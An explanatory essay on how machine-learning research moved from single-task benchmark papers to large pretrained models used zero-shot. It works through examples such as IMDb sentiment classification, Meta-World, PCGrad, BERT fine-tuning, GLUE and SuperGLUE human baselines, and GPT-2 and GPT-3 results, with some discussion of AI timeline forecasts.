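# From Task-Specific Benchmark Papers to Large Zero-Shot Models: How Machine-Learning Research Changed and What It Means for Forecasting AI

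## Two kinds of machine-learning paper

In a January 2024 blog post, Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google DeepMind, recalled that in "the good old days" people got excited about papers showing that a model trained on about five tasks then learned a sixth one faster. Now, he wrote, it is "all about large internet-scale models" that can attempt a wide class of tasks without separate training for any of them.

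The change Irpan described took place in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data. Until about 2019, a typical paper presented a model trained for one defined problem, or a handful, and reported a better score than the previous paper had. The leading systems now are large general models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people direct with written instructions. Irpan made his remark in passing, in a post about when AI might match people at nearly all paid work.

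Irpan was well placed to notice this change. On his personal page in 2023, he listed his main interests as deep reinforcement learning (learning from trial, error and reward) and imitation learning (learning from demonstrations), both applied to robots. Time on a real robot is expensive, so much of his work used data from other sources. GraspGAN, one of his first papers, used generated images to make up for a shortage of real ones. The bibliography dblp lists him as a co-author of RT-2, a 2023 paper with "transfer web knowledge to robotic control" in its title, so his own publications moved roughly the way he says the field did. In mid-2024, after eight years in robotics, he joined DeepMind's AI safety team. One reason he gave in *Switching to AI Safety* (Irpan, 2024) was that he expected software agents built on language models to work before general robots do.

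Still, this is one person's memory of his own corner of the field.

### Sentiment classification, done both ways

Machine-learning researchers use "task" to mean a defined kind of problem with inputs and correct outputs. In sentiment classification, for example, the input is a piece of text, such as a film review, and the correct output is "positive" or "negative", depending on whether the writer liked the film.

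*Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis* (Maas, Daly and colleagues, 2011) introduced a well-known dataset of film reviews for sentiment analysis. The download page at Stanford offers 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the catalogue entry *IMDb Movie Reviews*, a review counts as negative if it rates the film 4 out of 10 or lower and positive if it rates it 7 or higher. Reviews with ratings in between are excluded, and no film contributes more than 30 reviews. Positive and negative reviews are equal in number, so a program that always answers "positive" gets 50%.

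In a single-task paper built on this dataset, researchers typically start with a model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output for each input, don't have useful values yet. They run it on the 25,000 training reviews (the training set), compare its answers with the labels, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Then they run it on the other 25,000 reviews (the test set) and count how many it gets right. They use separate reviews for testing because a model with enough parameters can memorise the labels it trained on, so its score on the training reviews would be little evidence of how well it handles new ones.

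The last step is comparison. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, which lets separate teams compare their results. In the copy hosted by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the README file points users to results in the 2011 paper that they "may want to compare against". The new paper reports its gain over those results. The researchers end up with a program that sorts film reviews. If someone gives it a sentence to translate into French, it will still return "positive" or "negative", because it has no other outputs.

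Irpan's five-task paper is related to this one, but its subject is transfer learning, which means using what a model learned on some tasks or data to do better, or learn faster, on others. In the sentiment example, the researchers might train on reviews of books, kettles, hotels, restaurants and phones, and then show that the model needs fewer labelled film reviews to reach a given accuracy than a model trained from scratch. This reduces the training needed for the sixth task, but the researchers still have to collect labels for it and train on them.

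In a general-model paper, training is finished before the researchers turn to a specific task such as classifying film reviews. A very large model first goes through pretraining, a general stage in which it usually learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues pretrained GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets without changing a parameter for any of them. To classify a review's sentiment with such a model, a researcher writes an instruction, adds the review, and reads what the model predicts should come next. Brown and colleagues give an example of an instruction that would be enough for a person: "please tell me if this sentence describes something happy or something sad".

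Sentiment would then be one row in a long table of results. A general-model paper still uses the 25,000 test reviews for testing but does not use the 25,000 training reviews. It can therefore rely heavily on benchmarks from the single-task period even though it has dropped the method they were made for.

Between the two lies fine-tuning, which means further training of a pretrained model's parameters on examples of a particular task or group of tasks. In 2020 Brown and colleagues called it the most common approach of recent years. It is also a form of transfer learning, and a far more successful one than the dedicated techniques Irpan had in mind. A fine-tuned sentiment model starts from general pretraining and ends as a specialist. The four settings that Brown and colleagues distinguish differ in how much the researchers supply for each task:

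| Setting | Solved examples of the task | Do the parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Typically thousands to hundreds of thousands | Yes |
| Few-shot | Typically 10 to 100, placed in the prompt | No |
| One-shot | One, placed in the prompt with an instruction | No |
| Zero-shot | None, only an instruction | No |

The prompt is the text that the model receives. A few-shot prompt for sentiment would contain some labelled reviews, followed by an unlabelled one for the model to label. The examples can improve the model's answer, but they do not change the model itself. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest reported for any system that could not look things up, including fine-tuned systems.

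### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" is older than GPT-3 and used to have a narrower meaning. In 2009, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues asked in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* whether a classifier could recognise classes that were missing from its training set. One might want a computer to recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, but labelled pictures of all of them would cost too much.

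Their answer was to go through descriptions. Suppose that five yes-or-no questions describe every animal: whether it has fur, whether it has a tail, whether it breathes under water, whether it eats meat and whether it moves slowly. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a dog is then (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). The classifier *H* has two stages:

*H*(*x*) = *L*(*S*(*x*))

Here *S* takes the raw input *x*, such as a photograph, and predicts the answers to the questions. *L* then finds the closest match to those answers in a table of known animals. Training *S* requires pictures of some furry things and some things with tails, but none of them has to be a dog. As long as the table has a row for dogs, the classifier can return "dog" even if its training pictures included no dogs. Animals whose rows are unlike any others are easier to recover, because *L* can still find the right row when *S* gets a few answers wrong.

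Palatucci and colleagues tried this on brain scans. Nine people thought about 60 concrete words, such as "bear" and "truck", while a scanner recorded their neural activity. The researchers described each word by online workers' answers to 218 questions, such as "can you hold it?". They trained a classifier on 58 of the words, then used it to identify which of the two remaining words a scan belonged to. Across all possible pairs, its average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead described each word by the words it appeared with in a large collection of text, accuracy fell to 69.7%.

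The classifier was trained to decode 58 words from scans, and then did the same task with new words.

In the later sense of "zero-shot", a model is tested on a dataset without first being trained on it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain the difference in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, which introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They say that the term usually refers to unseen categories of object in computer vision, but they use it for unseen datasets, as a stand-in for unseen tasks. They trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet to pick out which caption belonged to which image. To use it as a classifier on more than 30 existing datasets, they put each dataset's class names into phrases such as "A photo of a dog" and chose the phrase that CLIP matched most closely to the picture.

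CLIP would fail the 2009 definition of zero-shot learning for most everyday objects. Radford and colleagues collected its training images by searching for captions that contained any of 500,000 terms, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. The images therefore almost certainly included common objects such as dogs. But CLIP was not trained on labelled examples from the benchmark.

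They also concede that an unseen dataset can be a poor stand-in for an unseen task. A dataset of house numbers from Google Street View clearly measures how well a model reads street numbers, but they find it unclear what real task is measured by CIFAR-10, a popular set of small pictures. On a dataset like CIFAR-10, a good zero-shot score mostly indicates that the model can handle a different sort of picture.

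"Zero-shot" has also been used inconsistently for language models, as Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote. People had been calling the whole approach "zero-shot transfer" because the parameters stay fixed, even when the prompt contained solved examples. Brown and colleagues therefore used "zero-shot", "one-shot" and "few-shot" to show how many solved examples the prompt contained. In the usage that has since become normal, and that fits Irpan's remark, zero-shot means attempting a task from a description alone, with no solved examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning for that task. The same footnote leaves open whether a model learns a new task at test time or recognises something from its pretraining. The term describes what the researchers supplied during the test, so it is weak evidence about what the training data contained.

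### Three claims that travel together

Irpan's two sentences make one claim about what researchers publish and another about what models can do. The post they come from makes a third, about when human-level AI will arrive. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may be close to worthless for another.

Showing that models became more general requires testing one model on many tasks, without changing its parameters, and comparing its performance with that of models made for each task. The GPT-3 and CLIP papers did this, and both report failures as well as successes. For example, CLIP was poor at counting objects in a scene, which most people can do. This evidence depends on the tasks being new to the model, which has become harder to establish as developers train on the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain.

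The way to find out whether researchers changed what they publish is to count papers, methods and datasets over the years. Recollections are a start. Irpan says that, as far as he knows, dedicated transfer-learning techniques such as PCGrad, which keeps training on one task from undoing progress on another, are now unused and get little further research. Publishing habits can also change for reasons that have little to do with how general the models are. For example, Irpan mentions that paid online access to companies' models opened the field to people without large computers of their own. Conversely, a hospital team that needs a tumour classifier may keep writing single-task papers however general the best models become.

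Irpan counts AI as having arrived when a system matches or exceeds people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. Some of that work is physical, and he points out that most of the data used by current models has nothing to do with moving about in the world. A model could get better at classifying reviews, for example, without getting any closer to stacking shelves. When he revised his forecast, he brought only the early dates forward and left the 50% and 90% dates unchanged. The main reason he gave was the success of training larger models with more computing power. He did not think that the algorithms for learning from unlabelled data had advanced enough to affect his dates.

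Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine-learning systems, shows that someone can accept that language models are general while remaining very uncertain about how much they will improve. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, he writes that even after GPT-3 he regarded them as toys that might help with single tasks "like sentiment analysis or translation". He changed his mind when the models became useful in his own work. But in a passage from the same essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, Carlini says he would not be surprised if models outdid human experts at most valuable mental work within three to five years, or if they made only ordinary improvements over five years.

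Forecasts have also moved a good deal since research practice changed. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* recounts that many experts grew sceptical of early dates during 2025, then began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records a smaller move in the same direction. Within about three months, one of its forecasters moved his median date for one milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The milestone is when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. General models had already been the centre of attention for years, so their generality alone can't explain why opinion swung one way and then back.

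## Until 2019: a trained model for each task

### The bold entry in the table

Researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, worked without benchmarks for decades. Senior researchers described that time in interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023). Much of their money came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which didn't ask for particular results. They presented their programs in small demonstrations, and colleagues were impressed when a machine did something no machine had done before. The field was small enough that people at a conference all knew one another, so they could use reputation to judge work, as researchers now use benchmark scores.

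In 1993 researchers released the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text whose grammatical structure people had marked by hand. Anyone with a parser, a program that works out the structure of a sentence, could run it on the same sentences as everyone else and count how often it agreed with the human annotation. After the first results came out, one interviewee recalled, "the climb started". Many interviewees date the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing fast and statistical models were replacing hand-written rules. Some thought that newcomers from statistics and machine learning had brought the practice with them. Others saw it as a way to keep track of progress once the field had too many researchers to rely on word of mouth.

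DARPA pushed in the same direction. According to one interviewee, this was due to Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001 and wanted to see metrics every year, whereas the agency had previously funded risky, ambitious projects. Other interviewees named two programme managers, Charles Wayne and J. Allen Sears, and a published tribute to Wayne dates the agency's change of priorities to the mid-1980s. The date is therefore uncertain by about fifteen years, which is a reason to doubt the account that credits Tether alone.

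Results tables show the best score in each column in bold. One researcher said that the immediate goal of a typical paper was to "get another 2% and get the boldface black entry on the table". According to the interviewees, a benchmark gain is the only kind of result that reviewers accept as a contribution without further argument.

Many interviewees welcomed the change. One said that comparing methods on benchmarks "really brought people together to exchange ideas", and others said measurement got the field to drop techniques that people liked for their elegance but that worked less well. The regrets were mostly about risky ideas, which had trouble getting funding if they did badly at first. The notable example was neural networks, which stayed out of favour until about 2011. GPT-3 and the models behind ChatGPT are all neural networks, so neglecting them was a serious mistake. Another complaint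 was that chasing gains of two percentage points rewards tricks for a particular dataset more than finding out how a model works.

The models that won these comparisons were specialized. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) observed in *GLUE* that most language-understanding models of the time were built for one task and performed poorly on text outside their training domain.

### Fifty jobs for one robot arm

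Some researchers hoped that learning one task would make others easier to learn. In reinforcement learning, a program needs far more practice than a person to pick up a single skill, but a robot that can already open a drawer ought to need less practice to open a door. By 2019 researchers had several methods for exploiting this, but they mostly tested them on tasks that barely differed, such as making the same simulated robot run at various speeds. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) objected in *Meta-World* that nobody could expect a system with such narrow experience to learn a really new task.

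They built a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects on a table, such as opening a window, pressing a button or inserting a peg. To give the tasks something in common, they kept the arm, its possible movements and the format of its input the same throughout. They also put the rewards on a similar scale, because a learner otherwise tends to favour the tasks with larger rewards. An attempt typically counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its target.

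Meta-World groups these tasks into sets. In the multi-task sets, MT10 and MT50, one network learns 10 or 50 tasks together, usually with a code that identifies the current task, and researchers test it on those same tasks. In the meta-learning sets, ML10 and ML45, the network trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then gets five new ones. It has no code to go by and only a little practice in which to work out what to do. The best results that Yu, Quillen and colleagues report, in a revised version of their paper, are these:

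| Set | Tasks in training | Tasks in the test | Best average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 | The same 10 | 68.3% |
| MT50 | 50 | The same 50 | 38.5% |
| ML10 | 10 | 5 new ones | 35.8% |
| ML45 | 45 | 5 new ones | 39.9% |

The meta-learning sets come closest to the experiment that Irpan remembered, with 10 or 45 tasks instead of five. The results were modest. The method that did best on the new tasks of ML10 succeeded 86.9% of the time on its training tasks but less than half as often on the new ones, even though the researchers had deliberately picked training tasks that resembled the test tasks.

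Novelty does not explain all of these failures. The multi-task sets involve no new tasks, and a network can learn each of the 50 tasks when trained on it alone, but the best single network for all 50 still failed most of the time.

### PCGrad, worked through

Training adjusts a model's parameters using gradients. A task's gradient gives, for each parameter, how steeply the error on that task rises as the parameter increases. Each training step moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction to reduce the error. The simplest way to train on several tasks is to add up their gradients and take one step using the sum.

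Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, suspected that gradients from different tasks were interfering with each other. They call two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. This is the case when their dot product, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, is negative.

Their remedy is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". When two gradients conflict, it removes from each one the part that points against the other:

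*g*₁′ = *g*₁ − (*g*₁·*g*₂ / |*g*₂|²) *g*₂

Here |*g*₂|² is the squared length of *g*₂. Swapping the two gradients in the formula gives *g*₂′. If the gradients do not conflict, PCGrad does not change them.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients for two tasks are *g*₁ = (1, 0) and *g*₂ = (−1, 1). Then:

- The dot product is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1, so the gradients conflict.
- The squared length of *g*₂ is 2, so *g*₁′ = (1, 0) + ½ (−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5).
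- The squared length of *g*₁ is 1, so *g*₂′ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1).
- The new gradients add up to (0.5, 1.5). The original ones add up to (0, 1).

For a small step, each task's error falls in proportion to the dot product of its original gradient with the combined one. With the plain sum (0, 1), this is 0 for the first task and 1 for the second, so the first task makes no progress. With PCGrad's (0.5, 1.5), it is 0.5 for the first task and still 1 for the second, so the first task now improves and, in this example, the second improves as fast as before. With more than two tasks, PCGrad corrects each gradient against all the others in random order.

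According to Yu, Kumar and colleagues, conflict between gradients is not harmful by itself, because their plain sum still points the right way to reduce the total error. They attribute the harm to three conditions occurring together, which they call the "tragic triad": the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the error curves sharply, so that a step helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other one more. They prove that if all three conditions are strong enough and the step is large enough, one PCGrad step leaves the total error no higher than an ordinary step would. This guarantee does not cover the example above, because its two gradients are too similar in length for the angle between them.

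When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, projection reduces both to zero and training stops. Yu, Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since each step uses a random batch of data and the gradients are noisy. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a competing method, objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step. It also takes the importance of the random order as a sign that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

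On Meta-World, PCGrad solved all 10 tasks in MT10 and about 70% of the 50 in MT50, while the same training method without it solved fewer than half of the tasks in each set. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on MT10 and 15 million more on MT50.

The gains on images were smaller. Yu, Kumar and colleagues split CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, into 20 classification tasks, and adding PCGrad to an existing multi-task network raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On 40 yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces, PCGrad's average error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for an earlier method. On indoor scenes with three tasks, such as estimating the distance to each point, a network with PCGrad had the best score on eight of nine measures. Their tests also showed that PCGrad's changes to the direction and length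 of the step both mattered, and that changing the length alone was much worse.

I am less sure about the size of the robot result, as anyone comparing the two papers would be.

In the PCGrad paper, ordinary training learned fewer than half of the tasks, but the revised *Meta-World* paper reports 68.3% on MT10 for the same kind of training. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that numerous undocumented changes to the benchmark after its release hinder fair comparison. PCGrad's lead over ordinary training may therefore be smaller than it looked in 2020.

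PCGrad also does not fully match Irpan's description. Its main experiments test models only on tasks they were trained on, and none adds a sixth task to five familiar ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues mention new families of tasks only as a possible extension.

### One pretrained model, a copy for each task

In 2018, language researchers had more success with pretraining a network on ordinary text and then fine-tuning it for one task at a time.

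In 2018, OpenAI trained GPT-1 to predict the next word, then fine-tuned it separately for each of 12 tasks (Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*). It set a new best score on nine of them, though its margin over specialised systems was not always large. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that GPT-1 averaged 75.1 on eight language tasks, against 74.0 for the best earlier results, and that it trailed on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with 91.3% against 93.2%. But the earlier results came from a variety of systems, while GPT-1 used nearly the same network for every task.

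GPT-1 reads from left to right, so its internal representation of a word doesn't depend on the words after it. Devlin and colleagues at Google wanted a model that uses the words on both sides. During BERT's pretraining, they picked 15% of the word pieces in a text at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The text came from books and the English Wikipedia and totaled about 3.3 billion words.

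To turn BERT into a sentiment classifier, researchers add one small layer. They put a special marker in front of each review, and the larger version of BERT produces a list of 1,024 numbers, *C*, at the marker's position. The new layer is a table of weights, *W*, with one row of 1,024 weights for "positive" and another for "negative". Multiplying *C* by each row and adding up gives a score *s* for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

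*p*(positive) = *e*^*s*(positive) / (*e*^*s*(positive) + *e*^*s*(negative))

If the scores are 2 and 0, the probability of "positive" is about 0.88. The training error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. It is about 0.13 if the review is positive and 2.13 if it is negative, so giving the wrong label a high probability produces a much larger error.

The 2,048 weights in *W* start out random. Fine-tuning adjusts them along with all 340 million pretrained parameters, in three passes over the labelled examples. Anyone with the pretrained model could reproduce each of the paper's results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, Google's rentable AI hardware.

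Other tasks need a slightly different addition. For a model to find the answer to a question in a passage, researchers add one list of weights that scores each word as the start of the answer and another that scores it as the end. The rest of the network stays the same, whereas earlier researchers had often designed a special network for each task.

BERT set new best scores on all 11 tasks that Devlin and colleagues report. Eight of the tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language tasks. Two are versions of the question-answering benchmark SQuAD, and the last is SWAG, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a sentence. On the first version of SQuAD, a group of BERT models scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people. On the second, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, BERT scored 83.1 and people scored 89.5.

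Larger models also did better on tasks with little labelled data. In one task, models had to tell whether two sentences from the news mean the same thing. On a set of 3,600 sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 79.8% with a 3-layer version of BERT to 87.8% with the 24-layer one. Devlin and colleagues believed they were the first to show convincingly that larger models help when labelled data is scarce.

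### How long the human baselines lasted

GLUE contains nine tasks, with training sets of 634 to 393,000 examples, and its overall score is the average across tasks. Wang, Singh and colleagues wanted to reward models that share knowledge across tasks, so they included some tasks with very little data. Their best system, which learned all nine tasks together, scored 70.0, while the best set of separately trained networks scored 66.5. Within the year, GPT-1 scored 72.8 and BERT 80.5, both using a separate copy of the model for each task. Models now shared knowledge across tasks mostly through pretraining, but joint training still helped. The leading system in May 2019, a version of BERT that learned several of the tasks together, scored 83.9.

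Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, then measured how well people do on GLUE. They hired non-experts online, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five people on up to 500 test examples. These answers scored 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that a model had reached 88.4 by early July, about six weeks after the date of their comparison of people with models. *SuperGLUE* introduced a harder benchmark to replace GLUE, leaving out candidate tasks that BERT already did well.

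| Benchmark | Published | Best score at launch | Human baseline | First known to be passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | By early July 2019 (88.4) |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | 29 December 2020 (89.9) |

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues expected the gap between models and the human baseline on SuperGLUE to be hard to close. Five months later, Google's T5 model scored 88.9, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Microsoft's DeBERTa finally passed the human baseline, and *DeBERTa* (2020) gives its score on each task.

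These human baselines are weaker than they sound. On GLUE's task of spotting duplicate questions from the website Quora, people scored 80.4% and BERT scored 89.3%, but BERT had trained on 364,000 examples and the people on 20. Nangia and Bowman also had trouble writing instructions that matched the labels. When they kept only the test examples on which all five people agreed, the human lead over BERT across GLUE grew from 6.6 points to 10.2.

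DeBERTa's win on SuperGLUE was narrower still. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) pointed out that a higher average does not mean a higher score on every task, and DeBERTa was behind people on five of the eight. Without MultiRC, a reading test in which several answers can be correct, people would have been ahead by 93.1 to 91.9. The T5 paper had already suggested that MultiRC's scoring might favour machines.

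The human estimates also relied on small samples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that the SuperGLUE team estimated human performance on some tasks from 100 test examples each. On a task of yes-or-no questions, one more correct answer would have raised the human SuperGLUE average by 0.125 points, which is more than DeBERTa's first margin. The SuperGLUE scores are good evidence that fine-tuned models had become about as accurate as briefly trained non-experts on these datasets, but they are weak evidence for much broader claims.

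### What fine-tuning still required

After BERT, a team with a new language task could download the same pretrained model as everyone else, add a layer and have a competitive system the same day, without designing a network or training one from scratch. In this respect BERT achieved much of what the earlier work on transfer among a handful of tasks had aimed for.

But the team still needed labeled examples. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 5,000 examples per task, its GLUE score fell from 80.5 to 75.8, and with at most 500 it fell to 68.5. One SuperGLUE task, identifying whom a pronoun refers to, had 554 training examples, and BERT did slightly worse on it than a program that always gives the most common answer.

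Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of BERT for each SuperGLUE task, and each copy was as limited to its task as earlier single-task models. OpenAI was already testing GPT-2 without this tuning in early 2019, but the systems at the top of these tables would still have needed fifty labelled datasets and, in most cases, fifty tuned copies to handle fifty tasks.

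## 2019 to 2022: attempting unseen tasks from a prompt

With GPT-2, researchers at OpenAI tried to do without labelled datasets. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a program trained only to continue ordinary web pages would learn many tasks, because people often carry out those tasks in writing.

### Why predicting text can amount to doing a task

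A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, in light of the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

*p*(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) = *p*(*s*₁) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁)

During training, researchers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the text people wrote. Some of that text contains a task together with its solution. Radford, Wu and colleagues found a passage in their training data in which a man says he hates the word "perfume" and finds it somewhat better in French: "parfum". A model that has not memorised the passage can give "parfum" a high probability only if it has learned both the cue for a translation and the French word. Similarly, quiz pages put answers after questions, and people who write long posts online often add a short summary after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't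 read").

A single-task model learns the probability of an output given an input, *p*(output | input). A general model must learn *p*(output | input, task), since someone may want the same English sentence translated, summarised or classified. Meta-World supplied the task as a code. In text, a few words can specify the task, so "translate to French", an English sentence and its French version form one ordinary string.

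A model trained on labelled translations learns to predict only the last part of that string, while one trained on general text learns to predict all of it. A model that predicted text as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. Radford, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to train a real model that comes close to this ideal. In their preliminary experiments, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled examples.

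To use such a model, a person writes a text that the right answer would naturally complete. Here is a translation task as a zero-shot prompt:

```
What is the French translation of "cheese"?
Answer:
```

And here it is as a few-shot prompt:

```
bread = pain
house = maison
window = fenêtre
cheese =
```

In both cases "fromage" is a likely continuation. The few-shot prompt never mentions French or translation, but the three solved pairs make it clear that the task is to translate into French and that the answer should be a single word. The examples don't affect the model's answer to the next prompt unless someone includes them again.

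For multiple-choice questions, researchers don't need to wait for the model to write anything. Brown and colleagues usually computed how probable each option was as a continuation, adjusted for its length, and took the most probable one as GPT-3's answer. This can favour options that are common words anyway. On three datasets they therefore divided by the option's probability after a bare "Answer:", with no question in front of it:

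score = *P*(option | question) / *P*(option | "Answer:")

Suppose a model is asked which material a magnet attracts and gives "wood" a probability of 0.03 and "nickel" 0.02. Judged by these probabilities alone, its answer would be "wood". But if "wood" has a probability of 0.006 after the bare "Answer:" and "nickel" only 0.001, dividing the first probability by the second gives "wood" a score of 5 and "nickel" a score of 20, so the answer becomes "nickel". Brown and colleagues used this correction where it helped on the development set, a batch of labelled examples set aside for such choices, so a score reported as zero-shot can still depend partly on labelled data.

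### GPT-2: good at prediction, poor at most tasks

Radford, Wu and colleagues wanted varied training text without deciding in advance which tasks it should cover. They collected about 8 million documents from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it. They trained four models and called the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, GPT-2.

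They first tested it on predicting text from datasets that other researchers had used for training. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*s*ᵢ | earlier text))

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 1/20, its perplexity is 20, the same as if it picked at random among 20 words each time. Lower scores are better, including on the two datasets below that use bits per character or byte.

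| Dataset | Measure | Best earlier result | GPT-2, no training on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Perplexity | 99.8 | 8.6 |
| Children's Book Test (common nouns) | Accuracy | 85.7% | 93.3% |
| WikiText-2 | Perplexity | 39.1 | 18.3 |
| Penn Treebank | Perplexity | 46.5 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity | 18.3 | 17.5 |
| enwik8 | Bits per byte | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| text8 | Bits per character | 1.08 | 0.98 |
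| One Billion Word | Perplexity | 21.8 | 42.2 |

GPT-2 led on seven of the eight datasets. Some of its largest gains came on small ones such as the Penn Treebank, where a specialised model had little training data. The exception, One Billion Word, is the largest of the eight, and its sentences are shuffled, so earlier sentences don't help predict later ones.

All of these datasets test the skill GPT-2 was trained for, and its results on other tasks were much weaker. Of those, it did best on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, where it scored 55 out of 100. That matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples, but a system based on BERT was already close to the human score of 89. GPT-2 also seemed to rely on shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

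Radford, Wu and colleagues measured GPT-2's translations with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 from English to French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. From French to English it scored 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had filtered foreign-language pages out of its training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. Their prompts contained example pairs, so this would later be called a few-shot test.

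"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) tested whether GPT-2 could summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each article and taking the first three sentences the model generated. These summaries scored 21.4 on the standard measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three random sentences from the article and 31.6 for its first three sentences. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the prompt did steer the model towards the task. The summaries also mixed up details, such as how many cars had crashed.

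Radford, Wu and colleagues judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice. The trend across their four models made the result interesting. On a set of factual questions, for instance, GPT-2 got only 4.1% right, but this was more than five times as many as the smallest model did.

### GPT-3: the same design, a hundred times larger

Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's design nearly unchanged and trained GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, along with seven smaller ones for comparison. They tested the models on tasks including translation, school science questions, arithmetic, unscrambling words, and analogy questions formerly used in the SAT, a US college entrance exam. On the analogies, GPT-3 scored 53.7% zero-shot and 65.2% few-shot, while the average college applicant scored 57%.

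Three benchmarks give a sense of the spread:

| Benchmark | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 (fine-tuned, able to look things up) |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 (Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters) |
| SuperGLUE | 58.2 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 89.0 (fine-tuned) |

The zero-shot and one-shot SuperGLUE scores come from the development set, and the few-shot score comes from the official test.

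GPT-3's clearest win was on TriviaQA. With no examples in its prompt, it beat the score of 60.5 set by the best fine-tuned system that could not look things up.

LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that the missing word ends the sentence, so a language model also assigns probability to words that could come mid-sentence. Brown and colleagues therefore rewrote the examples as fill-in-the-blank exercises, such as "Alice went to visit her friend ____", with "Bob" as the answer. GPT-3 scored lower with one such example than with none, but several examples raised its score by about ten points. The gain came from a clearer indication of what kind of answer the researchers wanted, not from an improvement in GPT-3's reading ability.

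A similar problem distorts the SuperGLUE row. One of the benchmark's eight tasks, WiC, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored 0 on it zero-shot, although guessing would score about 50. Guessing would have raised the zero-shot average from 58.2 to about 64.5, so more than half of the apparent gain from the first example could come from getting usable answers on this one task.

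With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, slightly above the 69.0 of a BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples. GPT-3 has roughly 500 times as many parameters as BERT, so the comparison shows that it needed less labelled data but not less computing power.

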